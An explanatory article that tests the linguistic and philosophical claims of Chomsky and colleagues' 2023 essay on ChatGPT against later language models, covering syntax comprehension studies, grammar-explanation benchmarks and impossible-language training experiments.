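# Noam Chomsky's 2023 claims about ChatGPT, tested against later models

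## The essay, its authors and the systems it judged

The New York Times published *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, a guest essay by Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull, on 8 March 2023. The essay is about the new chatbots of the preceding winter, mainly OpenAI's ChatGPT but also Microsoft's Sydney and Google's Bard, which Google had announced in February but not yet opened to the public. The authors called all three "marvels of machine learning" but argued that such programs lack the abilities that make a mind intelligent, namely explaining things, telling the possible from the impossible and reasoning morally. These claims partly described software then in use and partly predicted the limits of all later programs of the same kind, many of which have since been released.

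Chomsky, born in 1928, did more than anyone else to shape modern linguistics. He published *Syntactic Structures* in 1957 and, two years later, reviewed *Verbal Behavior*, in which the psychologist B. F. Skinner explained language by reward and punishment. According to The Conversation's profile for Chomsky's 95th birthday, the review kept Skinner's approach out of linguistics and helped to start cognitive science. Chomsky spent most of his career at MIT and later taught at the University of Arizona. Roberts is a professor of linguistics at the University of Cambridge. Watumull was director of artificial intelligence at Oceanit, a science and technology company, according to its *Opinion Guest Essay* (2023).

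Chomsky and his co-authors reported no experiment. The only ChatGPT output in the essay is from a conversation Watumull had with it about the morality of terraforming Mars. Otherwise they relied, in their words, on "the science of linguistics and the philosophy of knowledge". This is not a flaw in itself, since an argument that something is impossible has to come from theory, but it means their case depends almost entirely on that theory.

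### What ChatGPT was

ChatGPT was a little over three months old when the essay appeared. Fortune (2023), covering the essay that day, reported that the chatbot had debuted the previous November and that it and its rivals had since given out false information and held disturbing conversations with users. ChatGPT ran on a large language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text.

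In outline, engineers train the network by first collecting a great deal of text and splitting it into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. The network takes in a run of tokens and computes a probability for each possible next token. An algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that actually comes next, then adjusts the network's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make that token slightly more probable. This process is repeated an enormous number of times. To write something new, the trained model picks a probable next token, adds it to the text and computes the probabilities again.

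A model that predicts text well enough can do any task that a user can word as text to be continued. Hao (2025), in *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success*, gives the example of an unfinished line asking for the Italian translation of "The cats saw the dogs". The most likely continuation is a correct Italian sentence, so the model translates by predicting it. Researchers found that performance depended mostly on the number of parameters and the amount of training text and computing. The method also has a built-in weakness, because training texts contain falsehoods, and studies that Hao cites found larger models more likely to repeat them.

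After this training, a model continues text rather than answering questions, so companies train it further. In one later stage, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate sample answers, and training rewards the model for producing answers like the ones they rated highly. This stage shapes the model's tone, which requests it refuses and how neutral it is. A chatbot's reluctance to take sides may therefore reflect its maker's preferences as much as its abilities, which matters for the essay's claims about morality.

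Reasoning models were developed later and were not available to the authors in March 2023. They are language models trained further to work through a problem at length before answering. This training usually rewards correct answers, such as the right solution to a mathematical problem, whereas training on human feedback rewards answers that raters like.

### Why Chomsky expected statistical learners to fail

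Chomsky began objecting to statistical accounts of language more than sixty years before ChatGPT was released. His approach, generative grammar, describes a language by the mental rules that produce its sentences. Speakers constantly say and understand sentences that nobody has used before, so on this view they must know a system of rules rather than a stock of remembered sentences.

In 1957 Chomsky illustrated the point with "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical but meaningless, and the same words in reverse, which are ungrammatical. Since neither string had ever occurred in English, he argued, any statistical model would have to reject both for the same reason. Hao calls this plainly false of real language models, most of which give the first string a higher probability. She also defends Chomsky, saying that he was attacking a caricature, a learner that merely counts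 whole sentences, and that his deeper point was that a learner needs some principle for going beyond the examples it has met. Every working language model has such a principle, so on her reading the two sides agree. This is a generous reading, because Chomsky's wording was "any statistical model". He had drawn a conclusion about a whole class of methods from its weakest member, a precedent that is relevant to the 2023 essay.

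By 1968 his doubts extended to the computational methods of the day more broadly. In a passage that Hao quotes, he wrote that the structures these methods could realise were "simply not those that must be postulated to underlie the use of language". He doubted that general-purpose learning from examples would arrive at the right computations, but he did not oppose computation itself. The Conversation credits him with helping to establish the idea that thinking is a computational process.

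The ground for that doubt is universal grammar, the inborn principles that, on Chomsky's theory, limit which languages a human can acquire. The main argument for it goes by the name of the poverty of the stimulus. Take the sentence "The subjects who will act as controls will be paid". To turn it into a question, English speakers move the second "will" to the front, because that one belongs to the main clause: "Will the subjects who will act as controls be paid?" A simpler rule would move whichever "will" comes first, and it would yield "Will the subjects who act as controls will be paid?" Chomsky held that children follow the rule based on structure although what they hear does not force it on them. In the version that Hao sets out, the argument then runs in four steps:

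1. Infants learn their language either from data alone or with inborn help.
2. A learner that works from data alone can never learn anything for which it lacks the crucial evidence.
3. Infants do learn such things.
4. Infants therefore have inborn help.

This argument implies that a program that has no universal grammar and learns only from text ought to go wrong where children go right. Hao doubts the first step. She argues that neural networks are not blank slates, because their mathematical structure limits the patterns they can capture and makes them favour some generalisations over others, and that children do use data. She adds that we should expect the mistaken question about the subjects and controls only from a learner that forms questions by moving words, which most language models do not do. If she is right, the theory gives a reason to look for failures in such programs but does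 not establish that they must occur.

### Six claims

In the essay's central sentence, Chomsky and his colleagues write that a revelation of understanding "has not and will not — and, we submit, cannot — occur" if programs like ChatGPT continue to dominate the field. Readers can easily miss that condition, and the next sentences omit it. There, they write that the differences between such programs and human minds burden the programs with "ineradicable defects", and further on that the programs' predictions "will always be superficial and dubious".

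The authors briefly concede that the programs help with computer programming and with rhymes for light verse. They write that the day when machines surpass human brains in insight and creativity as well as in speed "may come", but that its dawn is not yet breaking. They therefore leave open the possibility that a machine could someday think. Their criticism is aimed at machine learning, which they call the most popular and fashionable strain of AI.

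Taken apart, the argument of Chomsky and colleagues makes six claims about these programs.

1. They misread sentences and cannot explain syntax. The test case is "John is too stubborn to talk to", which means that other people cannot usefully talk to John. The authors thought a program might take it to mean that John will not talk to anyone. "John ate" means that he ate something or other, and a pattern-matcher could extend the analogy. They wrote that programs "may well" make this mistake and did not report trying it.

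2. They learn humanly impossible languages as easily as possible ones. An impossible language is an invented one whose rules humans are thought unable to acquire as a native language, such as a language that places a marker by counting words. The authors carry the point beyond grammar: a machine-learning system can learn that the earth is flat as well as that it is round. Chomsky, in an e-mail, called this flaw irremediable.

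3. They need far more data than a child. The authors set a mind that builds a grammar from "minuscule data" against an engine "gorging on hundreds of terabytes".

4. They describe and predict but do not explain. "The apple falls" is a description, and "The apple will fall if I open my hand" is a prediction. An explanation adds a cause and a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened had something been different: without gravity the apple would not have fallen. Machine learning, the authors say, posits no causal mechanisms or physical laws.

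5. They do not conjecture and criticise. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, the authors hold that science looks for bold, improbable theories and then tries to eliminate the wrong ones. Einstein's idea that mass bends space-time was highly improbable, and it tells us why apples fall. A program that puts out whatever is most probable would seem to be built for the opposite job.

6. They cannot reason morally. Moral thinking, for the authors, means holding one's own creativity to ethical principles that are themselves open to criticism. In 2016 trolls had got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to spout racist and misogynistic messages. OpenAI avoided a repetition, on their account, by barring ChatGPT from saying anything new on controversial subjects, and it had no principles to reason from.

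The essay's last sentence sums up the charges as "amorality, faux science and linguistic incompetence". The claims about syntax, impossible languages and data draw on Chomsky's linguistics, while those about explanation and conjecture draw on the philosophy of science, so a result that refutes one group may not refute the other.

The linguistic claims are also in some tension with one another. A program that learned every language with equal ease, possible or impossible, would still learn English, including the sentence about stubborn John. A program that needed a thousand times a child's exposure might still end up with a perfect command of the language. Neither claim alone predicts any errors in English. The authors would presumably answer that such a program had memorised English without grasping why its rules are as they are, but that objection is about how the program works, not the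 errors it makes.

### What came after

The systems that the essay can be checked against arrived in a few years:

- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- 8 March 2023: the New York Times publishes the essay.
- 14 March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4, a stronger model, six days after the essay.
- September 2024: OpenAI releases the first reasoning models, under the name o1.
- September 2026: OpenAI begins to roll out GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5.5, which stood first at the end of that month in the index of the model-ranking firm Artificial Analysis.

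Chomsky had a massive stroke in June 2023, three months after the essay appeared. A year later, the Arizona Daily Star (2024) reported that he was in a hospital in São Paulo. He had difficulty speaking and the stroke had affected the right side of his body, though he still followed the news. The following week, rumours of his death spread online. His wife denied them, and the hospital said he had gone home to continue his treatment, according to ABC News' *Noam Chomsky's wife says reports of famed linguist's death are false*. He is now 97, and his lack of response to the reasoning models shouldn't be read as a concession or as stubbornness. A later statement by Roberts or Watumull could clarify how broadly they meant the word "cannot", but the March 2023 text is the one all three signed.

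### Three readings

That text supports three readings of nearly every claim, and they call for different evidence.

On the product reading, a claim is about the ChatGPT of early 2023. Chomsky and his colleagues clearly mean that product when they complain that its programmers had "crudely restricted" it. Only tests of that version, or of systems close to it, can settle such a claim, so the behavior of a 2026 model is irrelevant.

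On the in-principle reading, a claim is about what machine-learning systems can ever do, which is the natural sense of "ineradicable", "always" and "constitutionally unable". One clear success by a later system is enough to refute it. Failures can never quite prove it, although a failure that persisted while models grew a thousandfold would be good evidence. The objection that reasoning models are no longer "programs like ChatGPT" is weak, because the authors named machine learning itself as their target and a reasoning model is a neural network that has been through more machine learning. The objection has more force where a language model works with a separate, hand-written program that checks its answers.

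Finally, on the human-likeness reading, a claim means that such systems do not learn and work as human minds do. The authors say outright that the programs "differ profoundly from how humans reason and use language". This reading also fits the view, which The Conversation attributes to Chomsky, that neural networks are the wrong architecture for replicating human intelligence. Testing such a claim takes evidence about how much data a system needs, which mistakes it makes and what goes on inside it, because correct answers cannot settle the question.

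The authors write that the differences between these programs and humans "place significant limitations on what these programs can do". That conclusion needs a separate argument, because different methods can produce the same result. A pocket calculator, for example, multiplies quite differently from a schoolchild and gets the same product. Readers conflated human-likeness with capability from the first day. Fortune wrote that AI might never be able to replicate completely how the human brain works, which is both a forecast about AI's limits and a remark about its likeness to humans.

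The sentence about stubborn John shows how the verdict can depend on which reading of the claim is used. Suppose that the ChatGPT of early 2023 misread it, along with most sentences of its type, and that a model of 2026 reads them all correctly and states the rule behind them, after training on vastly more text than any child hears. The claim about syntax would then be true on the product reading and false on the in-principle reading. The human-likeness reading would be unaffected, and the quantity of text might even support it. Now suppose instead that the early ChatGPT had read the sentences correctly and explained them. The claim would then be false on both the product and in-principle readings, but someone who cared only about how human minds work could still consider that result irrelevant.

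## Understanding and analysing sentences

"John is too stubborn to talk to" leaves out who would talk and who would listen, but English speakers fill in both without noticing. John is the listener, and the talker is anyone who might try. If we add "Bill" at the end, John becomes the one who refuses to talk, and Bill is the listener. John is also the one who refuses to talk if we instead drop the final "to", leaving "John is too stubborn to talk".

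The difference comes from the final "to", which needs an object. When no noun follows it, hearers take the object from earlier in the sentence, where the only candidate is John. John cannot also be the talker, because English would then require "himself" after "to", so the talker is left unspecified.

"John ate" follows a different rule. The verb "eat" lets speakers drop its object, and John does the eating whether or not anyone mentions the apple. A learner who applied this rule to "John is too stubborn to talk to Bill" would drop "Bill", keep John as the talker and arrive at the misreading that Chomsky and his co-authors expected. The two pairs of sentences look alike because each has one sentence that ends in a noun and the same sentence without it.

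However, English is full of sentences such as "The soup is too hot to eat" and "The box is too heavy to lift", in which the subject is what nobody can eat or lift. These are much closer in form to the sentence about talking to John than "John ate" is, so a program that extends patterns would more probably extend theirs. The essay gives no reason why it would follow "John ate" instead.

Chomsky and colleagues wrote that programs may misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" because they "cannot explain the rules of English syntax". But people can use grammar without being able to explain it. Chomsky and colleagues themselves say that children build a grammar "unconsciously", while linguists reconstruct it "consciously and laboriously". A six-year-old who has never heard of a grammatical object can still understand that there is no talking to John. A machine might also use grammar without being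 able to explain it, so each ability needs its own test.

### Trying the sentence on ChatGPT

Readers quickly checked the essay's untested guess about John. On the morning of publication, someone started a thread about the essay on the discussion site MetaFilter, *Contemporary AIs "differ profoundly from how humans reason"* (2023). Thirty-seven minutes later, a user called justkevin posted ChatGPT's explanation of the sentence. ChatGPT correctly said that John's stubbornness makes it "difficult or impossible to communicate with John".

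In *The False Promise of Chomskyism*, a blog post from the same week, Scott Aaronson found it bizarre that Chomsky and his co-authors had never checked. He had tried the sentence that morning, and ChatGPT had passed. Aaronson is a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who was then on leave to work at OpenAI, which he disclosed in the post after a commenter asked him to. His test was also slightly different from the essay's question, because he tested whether ChatGPT could tell if the words were a whole sentence or a fragment, while the essay was concerned with who is talking to whom.

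Neither attempt proves much. ChatGPT could have produced justkevin's answer without working out the grammar, because the words "stubborn" and "talk to" already suggest someone who is hard to get through to. "Mary is too shy to talk to" would be a better test, because shyness suggests that Mary does not talk, while the grammar makes her the listener. Answers to the same prompt can also differ substantially between runs, so Beguš, Dabkowski and Rhodes (2023), in *Large linguistic models*, recommend using several similar prompts or running one prompt several times.

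A wrong answer would have been equally weak evidence for the essay. The sentence is now useless as a test because the New York Times printed it with its correct meaning, and training data collected since then may include both.

A commenter on Aaronson's blog, Michael, objected that such trials miss the point. In his view, ChatGPT lacks the capacity to interpret sentences, and its output merely has the property of "seeming-to-have-interpreted". Aaronson answered that by this standard the models only seem to write working code and do students' homework. Some of the essay's defenders may share Michael's position, but no test of output could refute it, whereas the essay made a prediction that can be tested, a wrong paraphrase of a particular sentence.

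### The argument from word statistics

The expectation behind that prediction goes back to Chomsky's 1957 argument from "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". He took the sentence to support his idea of universal grammar, and Artefacts of Writing's *Chatting about weightless LLanguage* notes that this idea still guided his response to ChatGPT.

The argument works well against the simplest statistical models, which linguists call Markov or n-gram models. These estimate the probability of each word from the one or two words before it. With a window of one word, the estimate for "green" after "colorless" is

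P(green | colorless) = count("colorless green") / count("colorless")

and the probability of the whole sentence is the product of such terms. If the texts never contain "colorless green", the count is zero, and so is the product. The ungrammatical reversal, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless", also gets zero. The model has no way to prefer one to the other.

Short windows also cause errors in verb agreement. In "The key to the drawers is on the table", the verb agrees with "key", four words back. A model that uses only the previous two words has just "the drawers" as context and will tend to predict "are". A longer window handles more sentences but still fails on some, because speakers can put any number of words between a subject and its verb.

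Modern language models instead represent each word as a long list of numbers. Words used in similar ways get similar lists, so a model can treat "colorless green ideas" much like the adjective-and-noun phrases in its training data. The models also use all the preceding text, up to a limit of many thousands of words. These changes explain how the models Hao discusses can rank Chomsky's sentence above its reversal.

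Some linguists still apply the 1957 argument to these models. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, call this the String Statistics Strawman. They reconstruct the argument as follows: language is a formal system that generates sentences from underlying structures; Chomsky showed that the statistics of word strings cannot capture such a system; language models learn those statistics, so they do not model language. They object that this conclusion confuses what a learner trains on with what it can represent. Children, for example, learn language from sound waves, but nobody concludes that they can represent only sounds.

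A system that works with probabilities can also use structure. Futrell and Mahowald point to probabilistic context-free grammars, which linguists have used for decades. Such a grammar is a list of rules for building phrases out of smaller phrases (for example, a sentence from a noun phrase and a verb phrase), with a probability attached to each rule. It assigns probabilities to strings of words entirely through hierarchical structure.

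This establishes only that a model trained on strings could have learned structure. Futrell and Mahowald accept that whether a given model has done so is an empirical question, and some of their evidence concerns the question-forming rule that Chomsky used to argue for inborn grammar. In 2018, McCoy and colleagues trained an older type of network to turn statements into questions, and it learned the wrong rule, based on word order. Ahuja and colleagues (2025) kept the training data but changed the training objective, and their models learned the rule based on structure, so the 2018 failure was specific to one training set-up. Other researchers have located hierarchical structure inside models and altered it to see how the output changes.

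Futrell and Mahowald concede that the structures in models are sometimes wrong and do not always generalise as people's do. They also want to keep linguistic theory, which they consider the best available account of human grammar. Their argument is strong against the claim that grammar cannot be learned from strings, but it does not show how well any particular chatbot handles English.

### Using and judging grammar

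Tests of chatbots measure at least three abilities, and much of the disagreement comes from confusing them. Using grammar means understanding a sentence correctly or producing a well-formed one. Judging grammaticality means deciding whether a sentence is acceptable. Explaining grammar, or metalinguistic analysis, means stating the structure or the rule. Most adults use grammar easily, hesitate over some judgments and could not draw a syntax tree.

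In *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2023) tested comprehension by asking a simple question about each of a set of short texts, written with common words and constructions. One text reads "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary", and the question is whether Mary deceived Lucy. Seven models answered each question several times, sometimes limited to one word and sometimes at any length. Four hundred people answered the same questions. The researchers collected 26,680 data points in total.

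As a group, the models did no better than chance, but their individual results varied widely. Google's Bard fell below chance, Falcon and Llama 2 were right 66% of the time, and ChatGPT-4 reached 83%. By the researchers' estimates, converted into percentages, a typical person was right about 95% of the time whatever the length of the answer, while a typical model was right about 44% of the time with free answers and 69% with one-word answers. Part of the models' higher score with one-word answers may come from the scoring, which ignored inconsistencies in those trials. The models also changed their answers between runs more than people did.

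These are poor results for systems that their makers were advertising as capable of reasoning. Dentella and colleagues also compared ChatGPT-4 with the 51 people who made no mistakes, which is a harsh standard because they were the top eighth of the human group. Some of the official answers are also open to dispute. One text says that Donna was kissed by Molly, and the question is whether Molly was kissed. The official answer is no, but the researchers admit that some readers take kissing to be mutual. Bard's results are still poor after allowing for both points, but the gap between Bard and ChatGPT-4 is a reason not to treat the models' average score as the limit of the method.

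The same paper lists how two earlier OpenAI models judged ten unusual or tricky sentences. ChatGPT-3.5, the generation Chomsky and his colleagues were writing about, got one right. It rejected "The key to the drawers are on the table", but missed the same mistake in a longer sentence about a village whose "fundamentally flawed ideas have not met the criteria". It also misjudged "More people have been to Russia than I have", which sounds fine but doesn't make a coherent comparison.

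ChatGPT-3.5 scored one out of ten on constructions that the researchers had picked because they were rare. Two of the ten are versions of the old riddle about where to bury the survivors of a plane crash, which also fools people and has little to do with grammar. The score therefore measures how ChatGPT-3.5 coped with trick questions, not its error rate for English.

Researchers can also test a model's grammar without asking it questions. They take a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, such as "The key to the drawers is" and "The key to the drawers are". The model passes if it gives the acceptable one a higher probability. According to *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026), this method has spread from English to Russian, Quebec French and more than a hundred other languages.

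The weak point of these tests is the answer key, because researchers often generate the sentence pairs automatically and native speakers do not always share the intended contrast. Checking the pairs with people is slow and expensive, so researchers may be tempted to use a language model instead. But if the checking model and the tested model prefer the same sentences, the check will keep the pairs that the tested model gets right and discard the ones it gets wrong. *LLM Validation* examines this risk on 348 English pairs, each rated by about 20 people, and 1,693 pairs in Quebec French, each judged by 12 native speakers. It reports that replacing human checks with a model makes the tests easier. High scores on a benchmark that no human has checked are therefore weak evidence of a model's ability.

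Hu and colleagues are the main critics of asking chatbots for grammaticality judgments. According to Dentella and colleagues, they object that this tests a metalinguistic skill that a model may lack even if it has learned the grammar. Hu's group published its own comparison in PNAS in 2024, with its conclusion as the title: *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*. A reader of Language Log's *Grammatical intuition of ChatGPT* (2025) thought it odd that a newer study cited neither side of this dispute and did not specify which GPT it had tested.

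The two findings are compatible, because a model can give the right sentence the higher probability and still answer wrongly when asked about it. Chomsky's own distinction between competence (what a speaker knows of a language) and performance (what the speaker does on a given occasion) allows for this. Linguists do not conclude from a slip of the tongue that the speaker has no grammar. Dentella and colleagues reply that people can correct themselves on reflection, while the errors of the models they tested could not be excused in a comparable way. That reply was fair in 2023, but reasoning models have since weakened it.

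### Explaining grammar

Beguš and colleagues tested explanation directly. In the 2025 version of their study, they gave four models 120 problems: 90 sentences written for the study and 30 invented sound systems, each with 40 made-up words. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 from Meta, and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Three graduate students in linguistics marked every answer as right or wrong, and the majority decided.

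In one task the models had to draw syntax trees for ambiguous sentences. "Eliza wanted her cast out" can mean that Eliza wanted to be rid of a plaster cast or that she wanted someone expelled, and each meaning has its own tree. In another they had to diagram sentences with recursion, where a phrase sits inside another of the same kind, and then add a further layer. One such sentence was "The worldview that the prose Nietzsche wrote expressed was unprecedented". In the movement task they had to mark where a displaced word had started out, such as "when" in "When do you think she will arrive?" In the sound task they had to find the rule behind each set of invented words. In one set, consonants such as "f" and "s" doubled between vowels.

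| Task | o1 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Diagram both meanings of an ambiguous sentence | 0.63 | 0.33 or lower |
| Diagram a recursive sentence | 0.87 | about 0.36 |
| Mark movement in a diagram | 0.93 | 0.20, 0.20 and 0.27 |
| State where a sound rule applies | 0.63 | below 0.14 |

The movement task is the most relevant to the essay. Its 30 sentences included what linguists call tough-movement, as in "John is tough to please", where John is understood as the object of "please". The essay's sentence about stubborn John uses a closely related construction. Of the 30 sentences, o1 got 28 right and GPT-3.5 got six.

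All four models did very well at judging whether a sentence was ambiguous or recursive, but those scores mean less than they seem to. The correct answer was always yes, so a model that always answered yes would have scored full marks. The trees and the sound rules are harder to get right by luck. The sound systems were also new, and a few followed rules so unnatural that linguists rarely discuss them, so o1 was unlikely to be repeating its training text.

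Beguš and colleagues suggest that o1 did better because it reasons step by step. This explanation is plausible, and it contradicts the linguist Roni Katzir's 2023 claim that extra time did not help ChatGPT. But the experiment cannot establish that the explanation is correct, because o1 differed from the other models in more than its reasoning.

Quanta Magazine's *In a First, AI Models Analyze Language As Well As a Human* contrasted the study with the essay's claim that explanations of language "cannot be learned just by marinating in big data". David Mortensen, a computational linguist who was not involved in the work, told the magazine that it seemed to invalidate the claim that language models are "not really doing language". The headline overstated the result, because the graduate students in the study served as graders and nobody gave the problems to human experts for comparison. Beguš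 and his co-authors acknowledge that o1, which got 11 of the 30 sound rules wrong, was far from perfect.

Murphy, Leivada and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about a later reasoning model. The team included all five researchers from Dentella's comprehension study. They gave 26 prompts to o3-mini-high, the small version of OpenAI's o3 at its highest effort setting, and repeated each prompt three times.

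The model handled the first seven, including working out what pronouns refer to and recognising "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs" as a sentence (dogs that other dogs follow also follow dogs). It then began to make mistakes, accepting "The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John", which lacks a verb. When the researchers asked for an ungrammatical sentence, it produced a surreal but grammatical one. On a list of 16 sentences, it caught all 11 ungrammatical ones but wrongly rejected three of the five grammatical ones. It also classified only one of ten borderline sentences as borderline.

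Several of these failures are real. A child can make a sentence ungrammatical by jumbling its words, and a model that cannot do so on request has not fully understood the request. Other test items are doubtful. One of the three "good" sentences that the model rejected was "Jimmy expected himself to win Saul", which makes sense only if Saul is something that can be won. Another prompt asked for a paradox more sophisticated than any existing one, which Murphy and colleagues admit was perhaps unfair. They also acknowledge that their sample was small and that they had no human scores for comparison.

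The most disputed prompt uses an invented word, "glart", which refers to a group of aliens and to "the action of pleasing". The model was asked whether "Glarts glarts glart glart glarts glarts" is grammatical and answered yes, which Murphy and colleagues consider wrong. Futrell and Mahowald, both professional linguists, reply that they are not sure how to answer the question themselves. The prompt does not specify whether the verb takes an object, or whether its subject pleases or is pleased.

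The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Drawing a tree for a sentence known to be grammatical is a different task from noticing that a verb is missing, and a model may manage one without the other. Murphy and colleagues found that one reasoning model was unreliable in early 2025. They infer that more computing power will not easily overcome this limitation in such systems, but 26 prompts to one small model are weak evidence for that forecast.

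Evidence from 2026 is starting to replace these results. Futrell and Mahowald tried the glart question on current versions of ChatGPT and Claude and called the output linguistically excellent. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the answer Murphy and colleagues had wanted, with the caveat that the answer might change if the verb's subject and object swapped roles. This was a one-off trial, a method Futrell and Mahowald say they do not generally endorse, and the string they print is one word shorter than the original.

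*M-GATE* (2026), a larger comparison, tests grammar and translation in many languages on models including GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. It tests some Claude models both with and without reasoning. Because the underlying model stays the same, this allows a cleaner check of the explanation Beguš and colleagues offered for o1.

### How the claim scores

On the product reading, the claim was partly right. The early ChatGPT passed the essay's own example in the two attempts described above, but two attempts don't establish how it handled such sentences in general. In Dentella's study, models of its generation often misread simple texts. The claim was close to the truth about explanation, since even a newer version of GPT-3.5 than the one used for the essay could diagram movement in only a fifth of the sentences.

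If the claim is about what machine learning can do in principle, it is false, because a machine-learning system, o1, has explained rules of English syntax, on new sentences, well enough to satisfy trained graders. One possible defence is that o1 had learned the theory from linguists' writings, but linguistics students learn it the same way. Another defence relies on the word "just", since o1 did not learn from data alone. OpenAI also trained it with rewards for good reasoning. This defends a narrow claim about text prediction alone, which GPT-4's low scores give some support, but not the broader claim about machine learning.

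A stricter version of the claim would require a program to discover an explanation new to linguists. Quanta noted that no model had yet produced anything original about language. The tests above cannot show whether a model could do so, because they involve applying known theory to new material.

Whether the models analyse sentences as people do remains open. On MetaFilter, justkevin, who had shown that ChatGPT read the sentence correctly, also warned against concluding too much from it. He imagined aliens whose language had the same rules as the board game Go. They would take the Go champion Lee Sedol for a fluent speaker, although he understood nothing they said. The test results are mixed. People rarely change their answer to a simple question when asked again, while the models in Dentella's study often did. But people also overlook the missing verb in the sentence about the doctor and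 the nurse, at least on a first reading, so they share at least one of the models' failures.

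## Telling possible from impossible languages

Chomsky and his co-authors wrote that the "deepest flaw" of ChatGPT and similar programs is that they cannot say what could not be the case. As an example, they wrote that these programs, unlike humans, learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility".

In Chomsky's theory, children learn language quickly because universal grammar excludes most conceivable languages before they hear a word. A program that learned every language equally well would have no such limits, so linguists could learn nothing from its success with English about how children learn it. But if programs with no built-in grammar learned human languages more easily than impossible ones, there would be less reason to think that children need a built-in grammar.

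Chomsky restated the claim soon after publication in an e-mail to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, sent moments after Marcus posted *Caricaturing Noam Chomsky*, which defended the essay against four attacks. Chomsky compared language models to a physical theory that covers both things that happen and things that cannot happen, without distinguishing them. He argued that such a theory would contribute nothing to physics. He also argued that progress would only expose the flaw more clearly, because if the models get better at human language, "by the same token they will improve their performance for impossible systems".

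In the e-mail, Chomsky qualified his claim that humans cannot acquire impossible languages, adding "except maybe as puzzles". People might work out a bizarre rule by conscious effort, as they would a cipher, without acquiring the language as a child does. His claim is therefore about how easily and in what way a learner picks up a language, so an experiment that records only whether the learner eventually succeeds cannot settle it.

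### How to make an impossible language

No community speaks an impossible language, so researchers have to make their own. They take a large collection of ordinary text, change every sentence using the same rule, and train a network on the result. They then train a second network of the same design on the original text and compare the two networks.

Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, made a dozen impossible languages out of English in this way. Their network was the smallest version of GPT-2, a forerunner of ChatGPT's models that OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 splits "They clean his very messy bookshelf." into nine tokens, with "bookshelf" in three pieces and the full stop on its own. Here is what some of the rules do to that sentence:

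| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| No change | They clean his very messy books he lf . |
| Shuffle the tokens at random | his . very he They messy lf books clean |
| Put every other token first, then the rest | They his messy he . clean very books lf |
| Reverse the tokens | . lf he books messy very his clean They |
| Put a marker four words after the verb | They clean his very messy books he lf P . |

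The letter P in the last row shows that the verb is plural. A singular verb loses its usual ending and gets an S instead. For comparison, Kallini and colleagues made a version closer to normal English, with the marker directly after the verb ("They clean P his very messy bookshelf"). The reversed text and the ordinary text that serves as its control each contain a marker of their own at a random place, which the table leaves out.

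They also shuffled tokens using a fixed pattern for each sentence length, so all nine-token sentences were rearranged in one way, all ten-token sentences in another, and so on. The result looks as chaotic as a random shuffle, but a reader who knew the patterns could restore the English.

To measure how well a network has learned a language, researchers usually compute its perplexity on sentences that were not in the training text. The calculation starts from the probability p that the model gave to each token of the text. The token's surprisal is

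S(wᵢ) = −log₂ p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

Perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprisal over the N tokens of the text:

perplexity = 2^[(S(w₁) + … + S(w_N)) / N]

If a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their surprisals are 1, 2 and 3. The average is 2, and the perplexity is 4. This means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens, while a perfect predictor would score 1.

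Higher perplexity on an altered language can come from the learner or from the text itself, and much of the dispute is about which. If a rule can be undone, as reversal can, every altered sentence corresponds to exactly one English sentence. An ideal learner would therefore predict the altered text as well as the original, so any difference in perplexity comes from the learner. No learner could predict the word order of a random shuffle, which can't be undone, so some of the extra perplexity comes from the text.

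### Networks that start from nothing

In *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, Bowers and Mitchell (2025) point out that the essay's words about "equal facility" linked to their own 2020 paper. For that paper, they trained recurrent neural networks, an older type that reads a text word by word and keeps a running summary of it. Some of the networks learned from reversed or partly reversed sentences, others from text with a scrambled vocabulary. They then tested whether the networks matched verbs to their subjects in number, and accuracy was high even in the unnatural languages.

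This supported the essay, but it came from one grammatical task and a type of network that ChatGPT does not use. ChatGPT is a transformer, which relates each token directly to all the earlier ones. Wang and Ma (2026), in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, trained both types and found that the recurrent networks performed about the same on ordinary and altered English. GPT-2, a transformer, did worse on reversed English, with an average surprisal up to 2.25 times as high. They trained each network only once per language, so the contrast could be a fluke, but it is a reason not to assume the 2020 result applies to ChatGPT.

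Kallini and colleagues trained GPT-2 five times on each language, each time from a different random starting point. Differences appeared after about 500 training steps. Perplexity was highest for the random shuffle, then for the fixed shuffles, and then for shuffles confined to short stretches of the sentence. Ordinary English had the lowest perplexity throughout. But the perplexity of the reversed languages was much closer to that of their control, and the languages with counted markers differed only slightly from theirs.

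Because the counting rules made so little difference to overall perplexity, Kallini and colleagues looked at the markers alone. GPT-2 predicted them best when they came right after the verb. It also learned to predict them four words later, though less well. To find out how, the researchers ran matching sentences with singular and plural subjects through the network, then copied parts of its internal activity from the plural sentence into its processing of the singular one. When the copied part carried the information about number, the network predicted the plural marker, P, instead of the singular marker, S. The networks developed the same internal solution in all three languages with markers, but the one trained on the natural rule developed it sooner, after about 1,500 training steps.

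These results contradict "equal facility" taken literally. Kallini and colleagues suggest that English has an advantage because of information locality, meaning that words that help predict each other tend to be close together. GPT-2 learns such text more easily because it is trained to predict the next token, and people may favour it because they process speech as they hear it. If so, a network could learn human languages more easily than impossible ones without having anything like universal grammar.

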